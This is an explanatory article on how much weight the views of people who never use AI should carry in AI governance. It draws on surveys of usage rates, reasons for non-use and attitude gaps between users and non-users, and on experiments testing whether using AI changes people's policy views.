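# How the views of people who never use AI should weigh in AI governance

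## Who counts as a person who never uses AI

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, technical standards and company rules that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and the bodies that write and enforce them. It covers large questions, such as whether a company may release a very capable model, and small ones, such as whether a school may mark essays with software. The rules apply to everyone in a country, including the many people who never type a question into a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that replies in ordinary language.

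On average, these non-users expect worse from AI than users do. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of non-users expect AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. A government that wants to follow public opinion on AI therefore has to decide, openly or not, how much weight to give non-users' opinions.

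How much weight to give non-users' views affects democratic legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision as rightfully made even when they disagree with it. Non-users may see little legitimacy in rules that enthusiasts wrote, and users may object when people with no experience of a tool decide whether anyone can have it. How serious either objection is depends partly on who the non-users are, and recent American surveys put their share of the adult population between 16% and 51%.

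### How many people do not use AI

The 51% are the people who said no when the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February whether they "ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The 16% are the people who answered "never" when Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewers asked 1,330 adults in February and March how often, if at all, they had used or interacted with AI in the past month.

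Both figures can be right. A person who asks a smart speaker for the weather has interacted with AI but may never have opened a chatbot. Annenberg's time limit has the opposite effect, since someone who last used ChatGPT in the autumn would count as a non-user there but might still say yes to Pew. The breadth of "interact" evidently has a much larger effect than the one-month limit.

Other surveys define AI use differently. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from the social research organisation NORC, separates personal use from use at work. Ipsos (2026), polling with the research group Epoch AI, and Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril* for Elon University, asked about use in the past week. The Census Bureau figures in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* count use by anyone in the respondent's household. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* covers only writing.

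| Survey | Period | What counts as use | Share of US adults not counted as users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | The same | 21% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Used a large language model in the past week | 35% |
| NORC | Nov 2025 | Uses AI for personal activities | 38% |
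| USAFacts | June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | about 43% |
| NORC | Nov 2025 | Uses AI at the workplace | 45% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Ever uses an AI chatbot | 51% |
| YouGov | 2026 | Ever uses AI to write | 51% |

Wording does not explain the whole spread. Ipsos and Elon both asked about the past week, only two months apart, and got 50% and 35%. More people said they had used a "large language model" (the technical name for the software behind chatbots) than an "AI service", although if anything one would expect the opposite. Differences in how the pollsters recruit respondents probably explain part of the gap.

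The direction of change is also uncertain. When Annenberg repeated its question in June and July, the share answering "never" rose from 16% to 21%, although 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents had also taken part in the spring. Over the same period, the share using AI "almost every day" fell from 22% to 16%. But Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reported that in the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls, the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

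Annenberg's five-point rise is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. Students' summer holidays don't explain it well, because the rise was steepest among people aged 65 and over, from 25% to 34%. Perhaps some respondents changed their minds about what "interacting" with AI includes. Individuals' answers about how often they used AI correlated at 0.66 between the two waves, where 1 would be a perfect match, so many people moved up or down the scale within four months. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that Americans are giving up AI, and the other surveys with a trend all point to growing use. In NORC's surveys, for instance, the share of people who never use AI in private life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

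Outside the United States, regular AI use varies with national income. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* and found that 66% intentionally use AI on a regular basis, with 80% doing so in emerging economies and 58% in advanced ones. The remaining 34% includes occasional users as well as people who never use AI. On these numbers, how much weight to give non-users' views is a larger question in advanced economies than in emerging ones.

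### Three ways AI reaches a person

Some people who never use chatbots still use other kinds of AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Thirty-five percent had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell with AI features, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% an AI thermostat. Since 51% of adults never use a chatbot, at least 11% of adults must read AI summaries without using one, which is more than a fifth of Pew's non-users. The share would be that low only if every chatbot user read the summaries.

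Gottfried and colleagues also asked people how often they think they interact with AI. The lowest available answer was "less often" than several times a week, which 34% chose. Leaving out "never" is perhaps realistic, but it means the question cannot identify non-users. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022) observe in *Non-user* that who counts as a non-user depends largely on how one defines a user. The workable definition for governance is narrow. A non-user is a person who reports never using AI tools such as chatbots, however the pollster worded the question, and a user is a person who knowingly uses them.

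AI can still affect a person who never uses it, even unknowingly, in two ways. It can make or shape decisions about her, as when an employer's software ranks her job application or an insurer's software flags her claim. Other people's use of AI can also have side effects for her, such as a data centre near her home, an employer who expects more output because her colleagues have chatbots, or a news feed full of AI-generated pictures.

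Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology who has never owned a car, described the equivalent position with cars. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (Wyatt, 2000), she lists how other people's driving affects her: she has to watch for cars when she walks or cycles, they worsen the air she breathes, they slow her bus, and the reach of public transport limits where she can live. She gets all the benefits of not driving that she can secure alone, such as saving money, but the other benefits are outside her control.

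A person can be affected by AI as a user, as the subject of decisions made with it, or as someone who bears its side effects. Anyone can choose to stop being a user, but the other two roles depend on what employers, agencies and neighbours do, and so on the rules that govern them. A survey that classes someone as a non-user therefore shows only that they don't use AI themselves, and they may still be affected in the other two ways.

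### Why people do not use it

Wyatt pointed to two American surveys that had unexpectedly found a group of people who had stopped using the internet. In October 1995, current and former users each made up about 8% of the sample. A year later, current users had risen to 19% and former users to 11%. Policymakers at the time tended to assume that everyone without the internet was waiting to get it.

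*Non-Users Also Matter* (Wyatt, 2003) sorts non-users by whether they have ever used the technology and whether their non-use is voluntary. This gives four types, and researchers use the paper's names for them. Resisters have never used the technology and do not want to. Rejecters tried it and chose to stop, for example because they were bored or had something better. The excluded have never used it because they cannot get access. The expelled used it until they lost it against their will, for example when the cost rose or they left the institution that provided it. These types call for different policies. Cheaper access or training might help the excluded and the expelled, but it does nothing for resisters and rejecters, who have decided against the technology.

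In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the 2,502 people in the Pew survey who did not use chatbots whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% |
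| Do not trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Think others would judge them | 3% | 11% | 14% |

The top three reasons reflect a choice, so most of Pew's non-users look like resisters or rejecters, though their answers don't show which. Until 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so someone who had tried ChatGPT once and disliked it still counted as a user. Pew now asks "do you ever use", so the same person counts as a non-user. Pew's 51% must therefore include some people who tried chatbots and gave them up, which matters for any argument that treats non-users as people without experience.

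Choice and barriers also overlap. Since 83% cited lack of interest and 55% cited not knowing how, at least 38% of non-users cited both. A retired man who doesn't know how to use a chatbot and says he isn't interested might be a resister. He could equally be excluded and have accepted it, and he may not be able to say which. Wyatt's scheme hardly fits people who don't know about chatbots at all. Thirteen percent of all adults, and 30% of those over 64, told Pew they had heard nothing at all about AI chatbots. If none of them use one, they make up about a quarter of non-users, and it would be odd to describe them as resisting anything.

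Pew's list of reasons leaves out cost, lack of a suitable device and a ban by an employer, which would most clearly identify the excluded and the expelled. It also leaves out refusal on principle. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a study at one American university, found that 13% of the students who answered its open-ended questions rejected AI on ethical or environmental grounds or because of what they thought it did to knowledge. These students ruled out AI whatever the assignment or deadline, rather than deciding task by task, which makes them resisters in the strict sense. Because the figure covers only undergraduates who chose to write comments, it can't be used to estimate the share of resisters in the population.

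A survey in Italy came closer to asking Wyatt's question about choice directly. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025, of whom 373 had used none of the listed chatbots in the past twelve months. They classed 151 of the non-users (40.5%) as facing a barrier of knowledge or skill, because these people did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them. They classed the other 222 (59.5%) as deliberate non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use in them.

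Seventy percent of those facing barriers wanted help understanding and using the tools. Among the deliberate non-users, 31.9% said they had no interest in ever starting, compared with 12.6% of those facing barriers. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. So most of the deliberate non-users, like most of the others, had not ruled out ever starting, and regulators can affect part of what stood in their way.

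The 40.5% figure is probably too low for Italy. Savoldi and colleagues recruited through social media, messaging apps and newspapers, and people chose whether to answer. Non-graduates made up 31% of the sample but make up about 85% of the population. An online questionnaire is most likely to miss people who struggle with digital tools. Any study that starts from users has the same problem. Chatbot companies' conversation logs, for example, leave out people who don't use the chatbots, a gap that *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) also addresses.

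### Who they are, and whether they will start

Non-use varies most by age. In the Pew survey, 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 58% of those aged 50 to 64, 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 34% of adults under 30. Income comes next, with about 59% of lower-income adults and 34% of upper-income adults being non-users. The most direct figures on education come from NORC. In November 2025, half of adults with no more than a high school education never used AI in their personal lives, compared with 22% of those with a bachelor's degree.

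Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at the same rate, and by 2026 the rates for American men and women were within three points of each other. Annenberg also found no gap between the parties, but 33% of independents reported no use in the past month, compared with about 20% of each party's supporters.

Italian non-users were also older and less educated than users. Forty-one percent were 65 or over, compared with 16% of users, and 54% were graduates, compared with 73% of users. But in Italy women made up 63.5% of non-users, and women's odds of using a chatbot were about 60% lower than those of men of similar age, income and education. Savoldi and colleagues also allowed for experience with older language software, such as machine translation, and found that the gap between men and women widened with age, from 5 percentage points among the youngest adults to 17 among the oldest.

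Most American non-users don't expect to start using chatbots within a year. Gottfried and colleagues asked them how likely they were to use one in the next twelve months, and 67% said not too likely or not at all likely, 16% said somewhat likely, 5% said very or extremely likely, and 12% were not sure. The 67% includes the 40% of non-users who answered "not at all likely", or about one American adult in five.

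Some of that fifth will presumably end up using a chatbot anyway, perhaps because an employer requires it. People are not always good at predicting their own habits, and the number of non-users has been falling in most surveys. But what non-users themselves say gives little support to a policy that assumes non-use will end before the rules take effect.

### What it means to give their views weight

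A group's views can have weight in a decision in several senses, and people who argue about non-users often mean different ones. Suppose a county is deciding whether software may approve or refuse applications for housing aid without a caseworker, and most AI users support the idea while most non-users oppose it.

The county might use equal counting, the ordinary rule of elections and referendums, which counts every resident's view once. The size of the group is then decisive. Non-users can block the plan if they are half the residents, but they will probably lose if they are a sixth.

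AI governance might instead give some people's views more weight than others'. One argument for giving non-users less influence is that they know less about what the software can do. An argument for giving them more is that non-use is most common among people on low incomes, who are also the most likely to apply for housing aid. Unequal weight needs a reason of this kind, and these two reasons support opposite conclusions about the same people.

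A third possibility is for the county to accept a duty to answer every objection on its merits, however many people raise it. If a resident objects that a rejected applicant would have no way to find out why, officials must respond to that point. They may still go ahead, but they must give her an explanation that she can examine and contest. This may be enough for her to accept the outcome as legitimate, when losing a vote without an explanation would not have been.

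Finally, the county could guarantee that any applicant can have a caseworker decide their application. This would protect non-users, however many there are, without giving them any influence over what happens to everyone else's applications.

A county could give non-users several of these kinds of weight at once, by holding an equal vote, replying to objections and keeping a caseworker available. But they are not interchangeable. Whether non-users are 16% or 51% of the public matters a great deal when officials are counting views, and hardly at all when they owe non-users an answer or a guarantee. The reasons for non-use matter too. Officials can answer the objection of a student who refuses AI on principle, but an eighty-year-old woman who has never heard of chatbots has raised none. Of the four kinds of weight, the guarantee of a caseworker is most likely to help her.

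## How the views of users and non-users differ

The weight given to non-users matters only where they disagree with users. If both groups wanted the same rules, a government would reach the same decision whether it counted non-users fully or ignored them. The gap between users' and non-users' answers to the same question depends heavily on what the pollster asks. Some questions are about feelings, such as whether a person is hopeful or anxious about AI. Others are about what people expect AI to do to jobs, schools or the country, or what they think the government should do.

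A person's opinion of using AI does not determine what effects they expect from it or what policies they want. A nurse might enjoy using a chatbot, expect AI to put many people out of work, and still oppose new regulation because she thinks existing law is good enough. Policy preferences are the most directly relevant of the three to governance, and users and non-users differ least on them.

### A wide gap in forecasts and a narrow one on policy

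The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults both forecast and policy questions in June and July 2026. It counted people as light users if they had used or interacted with AI between once and "a few times" in the past month, and as heavy users if they had done so "many times" or "almost every day".

| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
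| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Support new data centres in their area | 11% | 14% | 17% |

Non-users are nearly twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to have a negative impact, but even among heavy users, as many expect harm as benefit. A clear majority of every group gives the same answer on regulation and data centres.

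The 8-point difference on regulation may not even be real, because the groups are small. There were 253 non-users and 483 heavy users in the sample. Annenberg also had to weight the answers to match the population, which makes them less precise. The design effect of 1.67 measures this loss: dividing each group by 1.67 shows that the answers are about as informative as those of 151 non-users and 289 heavy users in a simple random sample. The 95% margin of error for the difference between 71% and 63% is then

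1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 151 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 289) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points.

The true gap could plausibly be anything from 17 points to slightly below zero. Ignoring the design effect would give a margin of 7 points and wrongly make the gap look clear. The design effect of 1.67 is for the whole sample and may differ somewhat within each group. For the 25-point gap in forecasts, the same calculation gives a margin of about 10 points, so that gap is real and probably between 15 and 35 points.

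A gap can exist even if it is not statistically clear. On the regulation question, heavy users are 14 points more likely than non-users to think the government has done about the right amount, with a margin of 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Non-users are more likely to choose either of the other answers, including "too much" (13% against 6%). The difference on "too much" is only just outside its margin, but the spring survey found nearly the same figures (14% and 5%), though mostly from the same people. Perhaps some non-users distrust regulators as much as they distrust AI. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to treat non-users as a bloc in favour of stricter rules.

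Opposition to data centres differed more between surveys than between non-users and heavy users of AI. In the four months between the spring and summer surveys, it rose from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among heavy users, increases of more than twice the gap between the two groups.

### Users expect more benefits, and milder harms

Annenberg also asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen particular areas, some in spring and some in summer. The table shows eight of them.

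| Area | Positive: non-users | Positive: heavy users | Negative: non-users | Negative: heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research (spring) | 31% | 72% | 27% | 10% |
| Education and skills (summer) | 14% | 44% | 49% | 31% |
| Government services (spring) | 12% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| The economy (spring) | 8% | 28% | 44% | 34% |
| Accuracy of online news (summer) | 7% | 19% | 57% | 49% |
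| Children's safety online (summer) | 9% | 13% | 66% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs (summer) | 7% | 16% | 58% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security (summer) | 6% | 7% | 68% | 69% |

Heavy users and non-users differ most where AI has the most obvious potential to do good. On jobs and privacy, heavy users are as likely as non-users to expect a negative effect. So when non-users argue for stronger privacy rules, most heavy users also expect AI to harm privacy. A proposal to put AI tutors in schools is more likely to divide the two groups, because many more heavy users than non-users expect benefits.

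A Maryland poll seems to contradict the finding on jobs, but most of the conflict arises because the Annenberg figures above combine "somewhat" and "very" negative answers, while the poll question measured how strongly people were concerned. Grutzik (2025), in *The Relationship Between AI Use and Concern About Its Societal Impact*, analysed the answers of 781 adults in October 2025 and found that 70% of people who never use AI were "very" concerned about it replacing jobs, compared with 41% of daily users. Separating the Annenberg answers shows that non-users and heavy users largely expect the same harms, but non-users expect them to be worse. In that survey, 41% of non-users and 26% of heavy users expected a very negative effect on jobs, and the heavy users made up the difference with "somewhat negative" answers. Privacy follows the same pattern, with 51% of non-users and 39% of heavy users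 expecting a very negative effect.

Even in Maryland, users and non-users shared some worries. Among daily users, 71% were very concerned about identity theft and 72% about misinformation, compared with 86% and 87% of people who never use AI. The share expecting AI to have a negative overall effect on society fell steadily with use, with no sharp break between people who never use it and those who occasionally do. It was about 75% among people who never use AI, 65% among those who use it less than monthly, 53% among weekly or monthly users and 37% among daily users.

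Question wording can also make the gap look wider. In Gallup's *AI*, a report on whether Americans see the technology as a threat, 71% of daily users of generative AI (software that creates text, images and other content) called AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances, compared with 35% of people who never use it. The only other answer offered was that AI is very different from earlier technologies and threatens to harm people. Neither answer fit someone who thinks AI is both unprecedented and useful, so the 36-point gap mixes a judgment about novelty with a forecast of harm.

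### Feelings, and the people who use AI most

Users and non-users differ in their feelings about AI at least as much as in their forecasts. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from October, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious. Among people who used it infrequently or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious.

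Yet 62% of the same frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 66% of all respondents. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% did. The 66% figure includes frequent users, so the gap between them and everyone else is larger than 4 points. An earlier Navigator Research report counted daily and weekly users as frequent, and they made up about half of respondents. If that was still roughly true in October, about 70% of everyone else wanted more regulation, a gap of about 8 points.

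Navigator's result matches Annenberg's figure, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference Annenberg found. The match is only approximate because Navigator grouped rare users with non-users and, in an earlier wave, recruited registered voters from an opt-in online panel. Together, the surveys suggest that heavy users are probably a little less keen on regulation than non-users, though most heavy users still want more of it.

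The heaviest users differ more from everyone else on some questions. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a poll of 1,501 adults that the research company Morning Consult conducted in late May. About 18% of them used AI several times a day. Of these users, 44% said they would trust the judgment of an AI company's chief executive more on AI regulation, and 34% said they would trust their member of Congress more. Among all adults, the figures were 26% and 34%.

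The survey included only about 270 of the heaviest users, so the margin of error on their 10-point preference for chief executives is also about 10 points, even before allowing for weighting. That is too uncertain to support the network's description of the result as an inversion of the general public's view. The heaviest users do clearly trust chief executives more than other people do, since the figures imply that only about 22% of everyone else chose the chief executive. They did not trust Congress any less; the extra support for chief executives came from people who would otherwise have been unsure.

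The same poll found that two-thirds of the heaviest users supported a local AI data centre, which is hard to reconcile with Annenberg's 17% support among heavy users. Annenberg's group was broader, but that can't fully explain the gap. People who used AI almost every day made up 47% of the group, so if two-thirds of them had supported a data centre, support in the whole group would have been at least 31%. Annenberg also offered "neither" as an answer, which about a quarter of respondents chose, and its survey came a few weeks later. The Morning Consult interviewers described possible benefits such as lower electric bills and school funding, after which support among all adults rose from 34% to 50%. It is unclear from the published summary whether the two-thirds figure comes from before or after that description. Companies with a stake in the answer, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA,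 sponsored the gala where the network presented the results. The two-thirds figure could still be right, but Annenberg's is the safer guide to frequent users' views on data centres.

Opinions on some more unusual policies also vary with AI use. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain. People who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning such systems and more supportive of developing them. People who agree that the government should regulate AI more may therefore disagree about which AI it should forbid and whom it should trust to write the rules.

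### Why young adults use AI more and expect worse

In the United States, people aged 65 and over are the least pessimistic age group about AI, even though non-users tend to be older and tend to be more pessimistic than users. Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as the older group to use chatbots. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of these young adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the older group. The older group is no more hopeful, since about 15% of each group expect a positive effect, but more of them are unsure.

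Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) covers 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, which allows users and non-users of similar age to be compared. Among those who never use generative AI, 60% felt anxious about it, 59% felt angry and 2% felt hopeful. Among daily users, 28% felt anxious, 18% angry and 38% hopeful. Young users, too, tend to feel more favourably about AI than non-users do. But young people tend to view AI less favourably than older people, and across the whole population this age difference outweighs the difference between users and non-users.

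In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 55% of recruiters who used AI monthly or less had a negative view of it, compared with 19% of those who used it more. Negative views were also more common among recruiters under 30 (43%) than among those aged 45 and over (22%). Retirement can't explain this age difference, since all of these people were recruiters.

This is probably partly because non-use means different things at different ages. Many older non-users have heard nothing about chatbots and may have no opinion to report, whereas only 5% of adults under 30 told Pew they had heard nothing about them. Young non-users have usually encountered chatbots through friends or at school, and may well have decided against using them.

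Jobs are another possible reason. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) quotes Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, who suggests that young people's anger may come from AI's threat to entry-level work, and notes that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest. The Annenberg data give this some support, as 69% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. But adults aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about losing their own jobs or hours (44%, compared with 29% of those under 30). Fear for one's first job also can't explain the widest difference between young and old, which was over the environment, where 67% of adults under 30 and 35% of those aged 65 and over expected harm.

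Much of young people's pessimism is also new. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The figure for all adults in 2026 was 39%. Daily users in Gallup's younger sample became less positive too. In one year, the share who felt excited about AI fell by 18 percentage points and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11.

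The type of question matters here too. For *How People Around the World View AI*, published in October 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In most countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned, and there was a small gap in the same direction in the United States. So older Americans could be slightly more uneasy about AI in their own surroundings while making milder forecasts about society. Younger Americans may also have become more concerned than older ones since the survey.

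The age difference does not extend to views on policy. In the Pew survey, 61% to 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the Annenberg survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over thought the government had done too little.

### What remains among otherwise similar people

Users and non-users differ in age, income and education, so those differences might explain some of the gap in their attitudes. Statistical controls address this by comparing people of similar age, income and education. Controlling for age alone should widen the gap, because young people use AI more than older people but also expect worse from it.

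The best estimate of the gap between otherwise similar users and non-users comes from Britain. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked them to rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether chatbots will create more harms than benefits (0) or more benefits than harms (100). People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 19 points higher than other people of the same age, gender, education and political position. The difference between men and women was much smaller, at about 7 points, and education made no measurable difference. Among people with the same chatbot use, scores rose by 1.65 points with each decade of age, so a 70-year-old would be expected to score about 8 points higher than a 20-year-old.

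The 19-point gap is between regular users and everyone else, and more than three-quarters of those others had used a chatbot at some time. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members take part in online studies, and 93% of their respondents had tried a chatbot. People who struggle to get online are largely missing from the sample, so the gap between regular users and Britain's non-users could be larger or smaller than 19 points.

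In the United States, the gap between users and non-users looks more modest after controls. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reanalysed an August 2024 Pew survey of 4,538 people, controlling for age, gender, race, education, income, region, ideology and other factors. The coefficient for AI use was −0.539 on a five-step scale from very positive to very negative, so the odds that a user gave a more positive forecast were about 1.7 times those of a similar non-user. That is close to the difference between men and women in the same model. The gap therefore remains after controlling for demographics, though the analysis did not weight respondents to match the population and the survey predates the recent fall in young people's enthusiasm. Neither study shows whether using AI makes people more optimistic or optimists are more likely to use it.

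The pattern is similar in other countries. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Seventy-five percent of those who had used AI at work were optimistic about it in their field, compared with under 40% of those who hadn't. But more than 70% of both groups were concerned about security and privacy, and worry about job security differed only slightly, at 16% of users and 23% of non-users. The sample was not representative of public sector workers, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

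There is less international evidence on policy. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven. They compared respondents by knowledge of AI and perceived risk rather than by use. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, as were those who thought AI was riskier.

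These two influences probably push heavy users in opposite directions. Heavy users expect less harm, which should make them less interested in regulation, but they are also better informed, or at least have heard more, which should make them more interested. In the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users. If the two influences partly cancel out, that would explain why the gap is 25 points in forecasts but only about 8 points on regulation.

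## Whether using AI makes someone a better judge of how to govern it

Heavy users have generally heard more about AI than non-users have, which suggests an argument for giving non-users' views less weight:

Premise 1: When a government decides how to regulate AI, the views of better-informed people should count for more.

Premise 2: Using AI informs people about the matters that the government has to decide.

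Conclusion: Users' views should count for more than non-users' views.

If a school board is deciding whether teachers may mark essays with software, it seems reasonable for it to listen more closely to a parent who has asked a chatbot to comment on her own writing than to one who has never used a chatbot, because the first parent has some idea of what such software notices and misses. The argument is weaker if the board is deciding whether to sell a field to a data centre company, because using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone about noise or electricity bills.

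Premise 2 is partly a claim about cause and effect. If using AI taught people things that mattered for regulation, at least some of them would probably change their views on regulation after they started using it. Some might learn a great deal that only confirmed what they already thought, but it would be odd if that happened to nearly everyone. If using AI doesn't change people's views, then users' opinions differ from non-users' for some other reason and shouldn't get extra weight for experience.

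### Two explanations for the gap

Part of the attitude gap between users and non-users may be a selection effect, which exists because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Part may be a treatment effect, which exists because using AI changes what people think. For the share of people who expect AI to harm the country, the gap splits up like this:

N − U = (N − C) + (C − U)

N is the share of non-users who expect harm and U is the share of users who do. C is the share of users who would have expected harm if they had never used AI. The selection effect is N − C, and the treatment effect is C − U.

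The Annenberg Public Policy Center put the share at 54% among non-users and 29% among heavy users. How much of this 25-point gap comes from using AI depends on what the share among heavy users would be if they had never used it. If it would be 45%, using AI accounts for 16 points, and existing differences between the groups account for the other 9. If it would be 30%, those differences account for almost the whole gap. Surveys can't measure this share because they can't observe what heavy users would think without AI. Rafe and Das accept that their own comparison of users with similar non-users has the same limit.

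Some indirect evidence points to selection. Lack of interest is the most common reason that American non-users give for avoiding chatbots, and they presumably lacked interest before they had any experience. But not everyone who uses AI chose to. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. If these people turn out to be as optimistic as those who chose to use it, that would suggest a treatment effect.

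Researchers can test whether using AI changes people's opinions by choosing at random who uses it. Users and non-users will then have had similar opinions beforehand, so any later difference is an effect of using AI.

### What the experiments found

In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They asked whether the workers would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human official for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and how to allocate food stamps. They then invited the workers back for one of two short jobs. One paid $3 and supposedly suited people good at seeing the bigger picture, and the other paid $1.

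Three days later, the researchers told returning workers which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of the hiring team had decided. The researchers had actually chosen both at random, and the jobs involved identical work. Everyone read eight short expert comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Some read mostly favourable predictions about AI, some mostly unfavourable ones, and some read about fashion. Four to seven days after that, an apparently unrelated employer asked again about algorithms in public decisions, and 1,502 workers answered.

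Having an algorithm for a boss made no measurable difference to the workers' policy views, whether it had given them the better job or turned them down. They had noticed it, since those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading comments about AI did change their views. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments also changed the views of workers who had started out sceptical. Neither kind of comment had much effect on support for using AI in decisions about punishment, such as parole, where support was lowest to begin with.

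This weakens Premise 2 but doesn't refute it. The workers were subject to decisions they attributed to an algorithm, which is different from using AI themselves, and only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then a few months old. The experiment mainly suggests that people don't readily connect a personal encounter with AI to a question about public policy. It also suggests that a few minutes of reading, which non-users can do too, can change views that the encounter did not.

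An experiment in Britain that July tested the effects of using AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults through YouGov and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, assessing the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

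Afterwards, the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should limit some forms of it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to help people like them and to have more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they wanted the government to do more for workers, especially through training, and placed themselves further to the left politically. Using ChatGPT evidently made them less supportive of limits on AI, but not of government action in general.

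A fall of 7 to 10 points is about as large as the whole gap on regulation between American non-users and heavy users. The treatment alone could explain that gap if its effect lasted and non-users reacted the same way, but neither can be assumed. Haslberger and colleagues asked for opinions within the same half-hour survey, while the helpful tool was still fresh in participants' minds. Everyone in the experiment also already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers couldn't build the chatbot into the survey. Twenty-three percent said they never used their account, but even they had once been curious enough to sign up.

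Haslberger and colleagues argue that recruiting account holders makes their estimates conservative, since complete newcomers would be more impressed. That is plausible for people who haven't got round to trying ChatGPT. It is much less plausible for someone who has refused for years on principle and might still object after three office tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about committed non-users, the people whose views the argument would discount.

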